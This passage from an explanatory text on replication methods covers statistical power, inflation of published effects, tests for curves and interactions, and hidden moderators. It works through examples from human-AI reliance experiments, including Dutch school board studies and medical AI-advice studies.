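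In *There's More Than One Way to Conduct a Replication Study*, Anderson and Maxwell (2016) argue that researchers should choose a method that suits their goal, which might be to show that an effect exists, show that it is negligible, estimate its size, or find out whether the new result is inconsistent with the old one. Most researchers don't do this. Heyard and colleagues report that Anderson and Maxwell examined 50 psychology replications and found that 44 judged success by whether both studies reached the same conclusion about statistical significance. Heyard and colleagues also found 50 ways to measure reproducibility and concluded that none is best for every purpose.

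The small telescopes test is usually more useful than the difference test for deciding whether to keep relying on an original finding, because it can be conclusive even if the original study was small. The difference test is the right choice for a claim that two populations, such as cadets and civilians, respond differently. Predicting what will happen in a real deployment requires an estimate of the effect and its interval, and a verdict of "replicated" or "failed" adds little to them.

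A significant replication can also disagree with the original. Lakens describes a study of whether exposing people to hostile ideas makes them judge others as more hostile. The original estimate was enormous, at 3.01 standard deviations. A replication across many laboratories found 0.06, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.12. This result is significantly above zero, so it would count as a success if significance were the only test, but it is about a fiftieth of the original estimate. Detecting an effect that small reliably would take 4,362 people in each condition. The replicators concluded that the procedure was unlikely to produce an effect that researchers could use.

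### Why published effects tend to shrink

Replications often find smaller effects than the original studies, even when the effects are real. One reason is that published effects are too large on average when journals publish only significant estimates.

In the invented example, an original study with a standard error of 4 points needs an estimate of at least 7.8 points to reach significance. If the true effect is 6 points, only 32% of studies this size would reach significance. Those studies would all overestimate the effect, with an average estimate of about 10.4 points. A reader should therefore expect to see an original estimate of about 10 points in print if the true effect is 6 points.

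The next table shows how this inflation depends on the true effect. The last column gives the actual power of a replication with a sample sized for 80% power to detect the published 10 points (own calculation).

| True effect | Chance that the original is significant | Average size of a significant estimate | Actual power of the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 12% | 9.8 points | 13% |
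| 6 points | 32% | 10.4 points | 39% |
| 10 points | 71% | 12.0 points | 80% |
| 14 points | 94% | 14.5 points | 98% |

If the true effect is 3 points, significant estimates are more than three times too large, and about 3% of them have the wrong sign. If it is 14 points, significant estimates are hardly inflated, because nearly every study is significant.

In Simonsohn's example, if the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations and each condition has 20 people, published studies will report an average effect of 0.78. He also calculates that if original studies have 50% power, which he considers highly optimistic, replications with a claimed power of 80% actually have about 51%.

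Vu (2023) shows that we should expect the replication rate to fall short of its target because of how researchers set the power of replications. Vu finds that this happens even if nobody searches for an analysis that gives a significant result and the studies don't differ in design or participants.

Random error in the original estimate can reduce power even without selection. A replication planned for 90% power has only 70% if the original overestimated the effect by 30%. If the original underestimated it by 30%, power rises to nearly 100%. The overestimate lowers power by 20 points, but the underestimate raises it by only 10, so errors in both directions reduce average power (own calculation).

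Inflation also affects the other methods. If the original estimate in the example had been 6 points instead of 10, the replication Bayes factors would have been 1.2 and 3.7 instead of 2.3 and 15. Inflation also makes the difference test find disagreement too often. If the true effect were 2.8 points in both studies but only significant original results were published, a replication the size of B would differ significantly from the published estimate more than one time in five, instead of one time in 20 (own calculation). Inflation doesn't affect the benchmark in the small telescopes test, because the benchmark depends on the original study's standard error and not on its estimate.

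### Whether either team made a mistake

A published effect followed by a null result is often what two competent teams should expect, so a failed replication is not in itself a reason for either team to blame the other. If the true effect is 6 points, and the second team plans for 80% power to detect the published effect of 10 points, the replication will give a null result 61% of the time. In that case, the original team was right that there is an effect, and the replication team followed a common procedure and reported what it found.

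Simonsohn rejects the argument, sometimes made by replicators, that researchers whose original study was too small deserve a failed replication. He argues that the purpose of research is to learn as much as possible, and that the researchers may have run a small study because they sincerely expected a larger effect. He also calculates that even if every original study had 80% power, one in five replications claiming 80% power would have less than 50%.

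The same reasoning doesn't establish that the original study was right. If the true effect were zero, some original studies would still find a significant effect, and most replications of them would give null results. A pair of results like the original and replication A therefore cannot show whether the true effect is zero. Replication B makes a large effect unlikely, but it doesn't show why the first estimate was so high. Luck, selective publication, a mistake in the analysis or a real difference between the participants could each produce the same two estimates. Lakens adds that direct replications can reveal a false claim that resulted from fraud but cannot identify the fraud.

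Evidence of a mistake in a study has to come from the study's materials, data or analysis. For example, trials without advice may have inflated the nine-country study's 4.5-point source effect. A reader can find that problem in the original paper alone, and it would remain even if a later study also estimated 4.5 points.

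## Handle effects that are curves or interactions

The methods for comparing two studies assume that each study's effect is a single number, such as a difference of five points. But Horowitz and Kahn's main hypothesis is a curve, in which reliance on AI rises and then falls as AI background increases. Other claims are interactions, in which the size of one effect depends on something else. For example, a testing label might affect skilled people more than unskilled ones. Curves and interactions usually take far more data to detect than simple differences, so null results for them are often uninformative.

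### Where the fitted curve turns

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1 and fitted a curve to 26,214 trials with AI advice. In their 2023 preprint, the part of the model that concerns background is

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289x − 1.547x²,

where x is the background score and the log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The standard errors of the two coefficients are 0.483 and 0.653. The slope of the curve is 1.289 − 2 × 1.547x, which is positive for low scores and negative for high ones. It reaches zero at x = 1.289/3.094, or 0.42, and this is the turning point. Horowitz and Kahn published the journal version in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, and a team planning a replication should check the coefficients there in case they changed during review.

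Starting from the reported rate of 20% at the lowest score, the coefficients give these predictions (own calculation).

| Background score | Position in the sample | Predicted switching rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest score | 20.0% |
| 0.20 | Median | 23.3% |
| 0.31 | Third quartile | 24.3% |
| 0.42 | Turning point of the curve | 24.6% |
| 0.86 | Highest score in the summary table | 19.4% |
| 1.00 | Nobody | 16.2% |

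The 16% that Horowitz and Kahn report therefore seems to be the predicted rate at a score of 1, which no respondent reached. (The highest score is 0.90 in their text and 0.86 in their table.) Within the range of the data, the predicted rate falls only to about 19%.

Few respondents fall in even that part of the curve. The average score was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. If the scores were normally distributed, about 11% of respondents would be above the turning point. The real distribution has a longer upper tail, so this figure is rough, but the falling half of the curve is probably based on about a tenth of the sample.

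The unadjusted averages also peak in a different place from the fitted curve. In Horowitz and Kahn's plot of the switching rate against background, the rate peaks at a score of about 0.2, then falls and levels out above 0.31. The fitted curve is still rising at 0.31. They attribute the difference to the control variables, the adjustment for country and the clustered standard errors. The first two could move a peak, but clustering changes only the standard errors. The difference may also arise because the model covers only two thirds of the 39,903 trials with AI advice, probably because many people did not answer the questions about politics or attitudes to AI. If those people tended to know little about AI, the model is missing data from the rising half of the curve.

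The turning point has its own margin of error, which depends on how the errors in the two coefficients are correlated. The preprint doesn't report this correlation. For scores distributed like these, it is probably between −0.90 and −0.95, which gives the turning point a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.55 (own calculation). A later study that found a peak at 0.3 would hardly contradict the original.

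The switching rate alone also cannot show whether people with the most AI background rely on AI appropriately, as Horowitz and Kahn predicted. An appendix figure comes closer to testing this prediction by showing what share of the answer changes prompted by the AI were improvements. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. A replication could confirm that pattern even if the switching rate did not fall.

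### Why cadets could hardly test the curve

The West Point cadets had an average background score of 0.41, almost exactly at the turning point, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The curve is nearly flat near its top, so the original model predicts switching rates of only 23.9% to 24.6% for cadets within one standard deviation of the average (0.26 to 0.56). Within two standard deviations, the predicted rates still vary by only 2.6 percentage points (own calculation).

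Because of this problem, called restricted range, a study cannot show how an outcome changes with background if nearly all its participants have levels of background at which the outcome hardly changes. Adding more cadets would reduce the standard error, but the sample would still lack people with very low scores. With about 1,040 trials of AI advice, a curve fitted to the cadets alone would have had at most about an 8% chance of detecting the original curvature (own calculation, assuming their scores are distributed like those in the original sample).

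Kahn and colleagues' straight-line model of following wrong advice, fitted to cadets and civilians together, gave a coefficient for background of 0.069 (standard error 0.116, 95% interval −0.16 to 0.30). The predictors appear to be standardised. If so, the coefficient is the change in log-odds when background rises by one standard deviation. For someone with an 18% chance of following wrong advice, that rise could lower the chance to about 16% or raise it to about 23%.

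That interval is evidence against a strong, steady effect of AI background in either direction, but not against a curve. If the original curve applied to this outcome, a straight line fitted to it would slope upwards among the civilians, whose average score was 0.25, and be almost flat among the cadets. The combined slope would be about 0.06, close to the estimate of 0.069, and the regression had only about an 8% chance of finding a slope that small statistically significant (own calculation). A null result is therefore likely even if the original curve applies.

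The changes to the background index probably do not explain the null result. With the old weights and without the added item on degrees, the cadets' average would be about 0.43 (own calculation), which is still close to the turning point.

The position of the peak also matters for Kahn and colleagues' claim that cadets start further along the curve towards accurate calibration than the young civilians do. The claim fits the unadjusted averages, where reliance is already past its peak at 0.41. On the fitted curve, however, cadets are at the point of greatest reliance and should switch slightly more often than the civilians, at 24.6% compared with 23.9%. They switched much less often, so the fitted curve can't account for the gap between the groups.

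### A curve that bends need not turn back

Horowitz and Kahn's squared term is significant, at 2.4 standard errors from zero. This shows only that a curve fits better than a straight line. Reliance could rise quickly at first and then more slowly without ever falling. Researchers often treat a significant squared term as proof that an effect reverses. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, looked at a dozen or so economics and psychology papers that tested for U-shaped relationships and found that they all relied on this approach.

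An invented example shows how a false reversal can appear. Five groups of equal size have increasing levels of AI background, and each group switches more often than the one before. The third column gives the best-fitting quadratic curve (one with a squared term), and the last column gives the best fit without the first group.

| Group | Actual switching rate | Quadratic, all groups | Quadratic, without group 1 |
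|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.1% | – |
| 2 | 22% | 19.5% | 22.1% |
| 3 | 24% | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| 4 | 25% | 26.5% | 25.2% |
| 5 | 26% | 25.1% | 26.0% |

The first curve falls between groups 4 and 5, although the actual rate rises. A quadratic cannot rise steeply and then stay level, because its slope changes at a constant rate. If it matches the steep rise between the first two groups, it has to turn downwards later. The fall disappears when group 1 is left out, even though the data for groups 4 and 5 are the same.

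In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) found this problem in a study of AI and creativity. Creative workers rated how much they used AI on a scale from 1 to 7, and their supervisors rated their creativity a week later. The published conclusion, based on a significant squared term in 188 pairs, was that creativity peaks at moderate AI use and then declines. But 38% of the workers rated their use between 1 and 2, while fewer than 10% rated it between 6 and 7. When Simonsohn removed the workers who reported the least use, the decline at high use disappeared.

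The nine-country data also have most people at low scores and few at high ones. The unadjusted plot is some evidence that the fall is real, because it does not depend on fitting a quadratic curve. But other differences between people with high and low scores, such as their country, could also produce that pattern.

### The two-lines test

In *Two-lines*, Simonsohn (2017) proposed a test that doesn't assume a quadratic. The analyst chooses a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the scores below it and another to the scores above it. To establish a rise followed by a fall, the first line must slope upwards, the second must slope downwards, and both slopes must be significant. In the creativity study, the test gave a p-value of 0.81, so there was no good evidence of a decline.

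The hard part is choosing the breakpoint. Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure moves it to give more data to the line with the weaker evidence. In his simulations, this detected real reversals more often than other ways of setting the breakpoint. One of the worst ways was to set it at the highest point of the fitted quadratic, which would be 0.42 in the nine-country study.

There are several objections to the test:

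- Two straight lines are obviously the wrong model for a smooth relationship. Simonsohn replies that each line only has to estimate the average slope over its range, which it can do even if the true relationship is curved.
- The lines usually don't meet, which implies an implausible jump at the breakpoint. Simonsohn considers this essential, because forcing them to meet would let the data on one side affect the slope on the other and could produce many false positives.
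- A flexible curve would describe the data better. He agrees, and recommends such curves for plotting, but an analyst has to decide how much to smooth them, and a reversal may appear with one setting and disappear with another.
- The original version could fail when the data were noisier on one side of the breakpoint. Yair Heller found an example in which it gave false positives about 20% of the time. Simonsohn corrected this by using standard errors that allow for unequal noise.

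Some researchers prefer a stricter quadratic test, which requires a significant rise at the lowest score and a significant fall at the highest. The nine-country curve would probably narrowly pass, with slopes about 2.7 standard errors above zero at the bottom and 2 below zero at the top (own calculation, using the same range of correlations as before). But Simonsohn notes that this test is valid only if the true relationship is quadratic. *Two Lines*, the journal article on his method, reports that quadratic tests find a false reversal 100% of the time in some scenarios, including when the true relationship is logarithmic and so never stops rising.

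Failing the two-lines test does not rule out a reversal, because the second line may have too little data. If the nine-country curve is exactly right, about 2,800 of its trials come from people above the turning point, and most of those people are close to it, where the curve is almost flat. A line fitted to these trials would show a significant fall only about one time in ten (own calculation, ignoring clustering). The original sample of 9,016 people was therefore probably too small for this test to confirm the falling half of the curve, and a sample of 236 cadets could not have shown whether the reversal exists.

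### Why interactions need so much data

A claim about a moderator is a claim about an interaction, so testing it requires an estimate of the difference between two effects. As Gelman and Stern argued, finding that one effect is significant and the other is not doesn't provide that estimate. Estimates of the difference are also much less precise than estimates of a simple effect.

Suppose N people take part in an experiment, half of them with AI advice. If the outcome has standard deviation σ, each average has a variance of σ²/(N/2), so the standard error of the difference between them is

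√[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N.

Now suppose that half of each group are experts, and the question is whether AI advice affects experts differently. There are four averages, each based on N/4 people. The interaction is the effect among experts minus the effect among the others, so all four variances contribute to its standard error:

√[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, the ratio of its estimate to its standard error is a quarter as large. Matching the average effect's ratio requires cutting the standard error to a quarter of its size, which takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

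The next table shows how the required sample size depends on the pattern of effects. The last column compares the sample size needed to detect the interaction with the size needed to detect the average effect at the same power.

| Effect among experts | Effect among others | Average effect | Interaction | Relative sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 points | 5 points | 10 points | Same |
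| 5 points | 15 points | 10 points | 10 points | 4 times |
| 7.5 points | 12.5 points | 10 points | 5 points | 16 times |
| 9 points | 11 points | 10 points | 2 points | 100 times |

An interaction is as easy to detect as an average effect only when the moderator removes the effect completely. If the moderator only weakens the effect, the interaction is much harder to detect. Unequal groups increase the required sample further. If experts make up a tenth of the sample instead of half, the required sample is 2.8 times larger, so the factor of 16 becomes about 44.

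The nine-country study may contain an interaction between skill and the algorithm's label. Among people with a perfect practice score, about 20% switched after advice from a well-tested algorithm and 16% after advice from a poorly tested one. Among people with low practice scores, the label made little difference. If skill does strengthen the label's effect, this could explain why the label affected the cadets more than the young civilians, since the cadets did much better in practice. But probably only about 5% of respondents had a perfect score. The four-point effect among them would then have a standard error of nearly two points, so it is not clearly different from the 1.7-point effect in the whole sample (own calculation).

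### Two recent null interactions

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six hard questions about details in films. Participants could decline to answer, and those who could ask for AI advice almost always got a wrong answer when they did. In a second experiment with 812 people, half gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that these stakes would make people decline more often, but that the increase would be smaller when AI advice was available. Declining to answer isn't a measure of automation bias itself, but the prediction is similar to the idea that raising the stakes does little to protect people from wrong advice.

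The interaction was −3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.4 points. Two more experiments made the stakes more prominent, and the last also showed the AI's answer automatically. The table gives the estimates in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Experiment | Effect of stakes without AI | Effect of stakes with AI | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (812 people) | 3.8 (3.3) | 0.4 (1.0) | −3.4 (3.4) |
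| Study 3 (843 people) | 8.9 (3.9) | 6.2 (1.6) | −2.8 (4.2) |
| Study 4 (853 people) | 4.8 (4.1) | 6.0 (1.6) | 1.2 (4.3) |

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI advice and stakes acted largely independently, but Study 2 alone could not support this. Without AI, the stakes raised the rate of declining by 3.8 points, so the interaction would have been −3.8 points if AI had cancelled that effect completely. The estimated interaction was −3.4 points. An experiment with Study 2's standard error would detect an interaction of −3.8 points only about one time in five (own calculation).

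In a power analysis, the team calculated that it needed 648 people for a 95% chance of detecting an interaction that is small by a common convention. In this experiment, that "small" interaction amounts to about 14 percentage points (own calculation), more than three times the effect of the stakes. An effect that is small by convention can therefore be unrealistically large for a particular experiment.

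Studies 3 and 4 are more informative because the stakes clearly had an effect when AI advice was available, so AI did not cancel the effect in those experiments. Pooling the three interactions gives −2.0 points (95% interval −6.4 to 2.4), while the effect of stakes without AI averages 5.6 points. AI could therefore still have halved the effect or left it unchanged (own calculation).

Whether an interaction appears also depends on the scale. In Study 3, the stakes raised the rate of declining from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. In percentage points, the effect was slightly smaller with AI. But the stakes multiplied the odds of declining by about 1.5 without AI and about 4 with it, so the effect on the odds was larger with AI, the opposite of the prediction. When base rates differ this much, an interaction can be null on one scale and large on another, so researchers need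 to choose the scale before they see the data.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help people notice an AI's mistakes. In one experiment, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. They could revise their own answer after each step. If explanations expose errors, they should improve accuracy more when the AI is wrong than when it is right.

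When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When it was right, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a net loss of three correct answers out of 108 (own calculation). The odds ratio for the interaction was 0.83 (95% interval 0.37 to 1.86). A ratio of 1 would mean that explanations changed the odds of a correct answer by the same factor whether the AI was right or wrong, and a ratio below 1 would mean that they helped more when it was wrong.

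This interval is so wide that it includes effects that would be strong arguments for or against adding explanations to any such system. If explanations made no difference when the AI was right, a ratio of 0.37 would correspond to a rise in accuracy from 34% to about 58% when the AI was wrong, and a ratio of 1.86 to a fall to about 21% (own calculation). The experiment had only about a 40% chance of detecting a ratio of one half, and would have needed about 75 students to have an 80% chance.

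Cohen and colleagues did not run a power analysis in advance, and they advise readers to treat this null result with caution. They also tested whether the interaction differed between written explanations and heatmaps that highlight parts of the puzzle. The interval for this three-way interaction was even wider, from 0.22 to 2.90.

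## Judge the explanations offered for a failure to replicate

Even when a replication clearly disagrees with the original study, the results don't show why. Researchers usually propose an explanation after seeing the data, and two studies nearly always differ in enough ways for some explanation to fit. A better test is whether the explanation predicts a result, in a study nobody has run yet, that competing explanations don't.

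### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Study that would test it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The replication was unlucky | The same replication with a larger sample | The original effect appears |
| The original effect was false or inflated | A larger sample from the original population | The effect is absent or much smaller |
| The populations differ | Both populations, doing the same task at the same time | The effect appears in only one |
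| Times have changed | The original population, tested again now | The effect has gone there too |
| The measures differ | Random assignment to the old or new version of the task | The effect appears only in the old version |

Repeating the replication with more people tests only the first explanation. If the effect is still missing, the other four remain possible, because each would also explain that result. Separating them usually means going back to the original population or task. The West Point study, for example, changed both the people and the year, so it cannot show which of the two made cadets differ from civilians.

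### Three experiments with Dutch school boards

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments with the same difficulty. Participants imagined that they sat on the board of a Dutch high school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. Each participant chose one teacher to let go.

Participants saw a short written evaluation and a predicted performance score for each teacher. A personnel officer had written the evaluations, which were positive for one teacher, mixed for another and negative for the third. Each score was 4, 6 or 8 out of 10. The teacher with the lowest score never had the negative evaluation, so participants had to choose between the score and the written evidence. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores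 were 95% accurate.

Studies 2 and 3 also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname and others saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan background. This tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a group stereotype.

The table gives the share of participants who followed the score by letting go of the lowest-scoring teacher. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the two conditions. The figures for the teacher's name cover only participants of Dutch descent (792 in study 2 and 1,203 in study 3).

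| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
| Date | February 2020 | March 2020 | February 2021 |
| Followed the algorithm's score | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Followed the consultants' score | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Odds ratio for the algorithm (95% interval) | 0.96 (0.58 to 1.58) | 1.16 (0.75 to 1.80) | 0.54 (0.34 to 0.83) |
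| Followed the score, Moroccan-Dutch name | – | 12.3% | 5.0% |
| Followed the score, Dutch name | – | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Odds ratio for the Moroccan-Dutch name (95% interval) | – | 1.50 (0.95 to 2.40) | 0.57 (0.35 to 0.91) |

### The algorithm label

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc predicted that people would follow the algorithm more than the consultants, and they correctly conclude that none of the three studies supports this. In study 3, however, civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than the consultants, whereas citizens in the earlier studies had followed both about equally often. The civil servants' odds ratio of 0.54 also differs significantly from the citizens' pooled ratio of 1.07 (p = 0.015, own calculation).

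The null results among citizens are weaker evidence than one would expect from the sample sizes. The researchers planned study 1 to have 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 1.5, assuming that 30% of participants would follow the consultants' score. Only 12% did, which cut the power to about 48% (own calculation, using the planned one-sided test). Pooling the two citizen studies excludes odds ratios above 1.48, but the algorithm label could still raise the share who follow the score from 10.5% to nearly 15%.

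It is also unclear what the low rates mean. The task has no right answer, and a participant who believed the claim of 95% accuracy had good reason to follow the score. About four citizens in five instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. They may not have believed the claim, whatever the stated source of the score, and if they ignored the score, a label naming its source could make little difference to their choice.

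### Whether studies 2 and 3 disagree

In study 3, civil servants were significantly less likely to follow a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-Dutch name (p = 0.020). The article's abstract reports that the study found no selective adherence, which sounds like a null result. The result from study 2 is less certain because it is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042; two-sided p = 0.083). One-sided tests are legitimate for a prediction registered in advance, as this one was, but a team that relies on them has agreed to treat any result in the other direction as a null.

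One study has a nearly significant positive effect and the other a significant negative one. To test whether they disagree, we need the difference between the two effects. On the log-odds scale, the effects are 0.41 and −0.56, each with a standard error of about 0.24. The difference is 0.97 with a standard error of 0.34, which puts it 2.8 standard errors from zero (p = 0.004, own calculation). The two groups probably responded differently to the teacher's name.

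Chance is a poor explanation for the replication's result. If the true odds ratio among civil servants were 1.5, a study the size of the replication would fail to reach two-sided significance about 60% of the time, but it would almost never produce an estimate as low as 0.57.

Changes to the task are also unlikely to explain the failure to replicate. Study 2 used two versions, one in which the teacher with the lowest score had the best evaluation and one in which that teacher's evaluation was mixed. For technical reasons, study 3 used only the first. The researchers report a similar pattern for both versions in study 2. If the odds ratio was 1.5 in the half of study 2 that used the first version, that half alone would still differ significantly from study 3 (p = 0.02, own calculation). Study 3 also dropped the attention check, but inattentive participants could only pull the odds ratio towards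 1, not below it.

It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the original finding was false. The interval from study 2 includes 1, so citizens may never have treated the two names differently. When the researchers excluded participants who had not read the task properly, the odds ratio fell to 1.39 and was no longer significant, though the sample was also smaller. The data are stronger evidence of a difference between citizens and civil servants than of discrimination by citizens.

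### The scandal as an explanation

Between the two studies, the Netherlands had a political crisis over a similar kind of decision. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims for checking, with nationality as one of its criteria. Officials wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality. A parliamentary report came out in December 2020, the government resigned in mid-January 2021, and Study 3 began on 2 February.

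Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider three explanations for the result:

- Civil servants may be better at overcoming prejudice because of their training or background. The researchers doubt this, because other studies have found discrimination among highly educated professionals.
- Civil servants may have given the answers they thought looked best. The researchers find this plausible, since a panel linked to the government had invited them.
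- The scandal may have made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is the explanation the researchers prefer.

The scandal is a specific, well-documented event, and its subject closely matches the experiment's. The researchers also write that they expected it to affect the answers and went ahead anyway. But they describe preregistrations only for the first two studies. They designed study 3 to replicate selective adherence, not to test the effect of a scandal, and they explained the reversal after they had seen it.

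Their best evidence for the scandal explanation concerns the algorithm label. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm's score and 8.8% followed the consultants', a difference that was not significant. The researchers take this as a sign that the full sample relied less on the algorithm because of the scandal.

This is the common mistake of comparing a significant result with a non-significant one. The published percentages imply that about 3.6% of the other civil servants followed the algorithm and 8.6% followed the consultants. The odds ratios are 0.40 for those who knew about public algorithms and 0.77 for those who did not, with a p-value of about 0.16 for the difference (own calculation). The pattern fits the scandal explanation, but chance could easily have produced it.

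The article does not report the same split for the teacher's name. About a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of algorithm use. If only these people had changed their behaviour, and the odds ratio among the rest was still 1.5, the overall rate of letting the Moroccan-Dutch teacher go would have been about 8% even if nobody in the first group had done so. The observed rate was 5% (own rough calculation, assuming both groups treated the Dutch name alike).

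If the scandal explains the failure to replicate, it must have affected many people who did not mention it. That is quite possible, because someone can know why a government fell without thinking of the scandal as being about algorithms. But then the survey had no good measure of who knew about the scandal, and so no group of unaffected civil servants to compare with the rest.

### Which samples would separate the explanations

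Study 3 changed both the population and the date. Two further samples would have separated their effects, but the researchers had neither. The table gives the odds ratio that each explanation predicts for the Moroccan-Dutch name, taking the estimates from studies 2 and 3 at face value.

| Sample | If the populations differ | If the scandal changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, just after the scandal | About 1.5 | Well below 1.5 |
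| Civil servants, before the scandal | About 0.6 | About 1.5 |
| Civil servants in a similar country with no such scandal | About 0.6 | About 1.5 |
| Citizens, with a reminder of the scandal for a random half | The same in both halves | Lower in the half with the reminder |

It is too late to collect the first two samples. The third is possible but imperfect, because countries differ in other ways. The last would be the most convincing, since random assignment makes the two halves alike in everything except the reminder. It would work only if citizens without the reminder showed a clear bias, which is in doubt after study 2. To test whether civil servants were trying to look good, a team could recruit some through a commercial panel and compare their answers with those from the government-linked panel.

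Such studies would have to be large. With groups the size of those in studies 2 and 3, a study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one between those two studies, but only about a 30% chance if the true difference were half as big on the log-odds scale (own calculation).

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute tested in three experiments whether warnings stop people from adopting an AI's errors, and concluded that emphasising the risk of error helps. This makes it more plausible that a public scandal could reduce reliance on algorithms. It is less relevant to the role of the teacher's name, because civil servants tended to be more lenient towards the Moroccan-Dutch teacher whether the advice came from an algorithm or from consultants.

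*Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* describes a follow-up in which Busuioc and Alon-Barkat repeat their earlier experiment and make randomly chosen participants accountable for their decisions. Officials may have felt more accountable after the scandal, so the follow-up tests one way the scandal could have affected their decisions. It cannot show whether the scandal had that effect in 2021.

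### The dispute over hidden moderators

The scandal is what psychologists call a hidden moderator, an unmeasured feature of the people or the setting that changes an effect. Defenders of an original finding often suggest that a hidden moderator explains a failed replication. Critics reply that this explanation can excuse any failure, because no two studies are identical.

In 2016, Jay Van Bavel and colleagues analyzed the 100 psychology studies that a large team had repeated in 2015. Raters scored how much results on each topic were likely to depend on time, culture and place. Studies on topics with higher scores replicated less often, even after the researchers adjusted for features such as effect size and power.

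Yoel Inbar, another psychologist, replied that the link might be spurious. Social psychology studies had higher scores than cognitive psychology studies and replicated less often, perhaps for unrelated reasons such as weaker original evidence. Within each field, the scores hardly predicted replication at all. Van Bavel and colleagues answered that sensitivity to context might partly explain why the two fields differ. In that case, comparing studies only within a field would remove much of its effect. Correlations among 100 published studies cannot show which explanation is right.

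Many Labs 2, published in 2018, tested whether hidden differences between samples explain failures to replicate. It repeated 28 findings with about 15,000 people from 36 countries and territories, using dozens of samples for each finding. About half of the effects reappeared. If hidden differences had caused the failures, the missing effects should have appeared in some places but not others. Most were missing almost everywhere, and only one effect that was close to zero overall varied between samples more than chance would explain. The variation was mostly among the larger effects.

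Many Labs 5, published in 2020, tested the complaint that replicators use the wrong procedure. It revisited ten replications from the 2015 project whose designs the original researchers had criticised in advance. Experts reviewed and revised the procedures, and laboratories then ran the old and revised versions with new participants. The revisions made almost no difference to the median correlation, which was 0.04 with the old procedures and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

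These results are a good reason to doubt a hidden moderator when the only evidence for it is the failure to replicate. They count less against the scandal explanation, because the Dutch studies differ by more than chance would readily explain and the proposed moderator is a major public event about the behaviour under test. Many Labs 2 also compared places at about the same time, so it provides little evidence about what happens when attitudes shift across a whole country.

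### Medical students and physicians

A common explanation for a failed replication is that professionals are more careful than the students or members of the public in the original study. Helena Matute, a psychologist at the University of Deusto in Spain, and several colleagues have tested this by checking whether effects found in ordinary participants also appear in medical ones.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked participants to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of tissue. Each image was a grid of dark and light cells, and participants only had to decide which colour was more common. An AI gave correct advice on 50 of the 60 images and wrong advice on the other ten, all of which had the same 40:60 mix of colours. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten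 images, and those without it 0.7.

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the task with 86 medical students. They thought these students might feel more responsible in a task that resembled their future work, and so rely less on the AI. Students with the AI misclassified 35% of the ten images, compared with 1% for those without it. After the researchers removed the AI, the students who had used it still misclassified 26% of images of this kind.

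The effect was larger among the medical students, at 34 percentage points compared with 15. The published test treats every answer as independent, but the difference between the two studies remains significant even if each medical student got either all ten images right or all ten wrong (p = 0.03, own calculation). This is strong evidence against the idea that medical students are less prone to this kind of error, but we can't draw conclusions about medical expertise from it, because the task required none and the students were 20 years old on average.

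In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave practising physicians a different task. The physicians saw 60 fictitious patients, each with an AI's label of high or low sensitivity to a drug. They decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect on both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

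| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Share treated, high-sensitivity label | 89% | 78% |
| Share treated, low-sensitivity label | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, high-sensitivity label | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, low-sensitivity label | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

An earlier version of the experiment had found the same pattern among anonymous internet users. The later version tested physicians instead and also described the labels as coming from an AI. If the effect had disappeared, nobody could have told whether the physicians were more careful or the mention of AI had made them suspicious. Since the effect reappeared, this ambiguity matters less, although the two changes could in principle have cancelled out. The experiments also do not show that the labels' stated source affected the physicians,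 because none of them saw the same labels attributed to a person.

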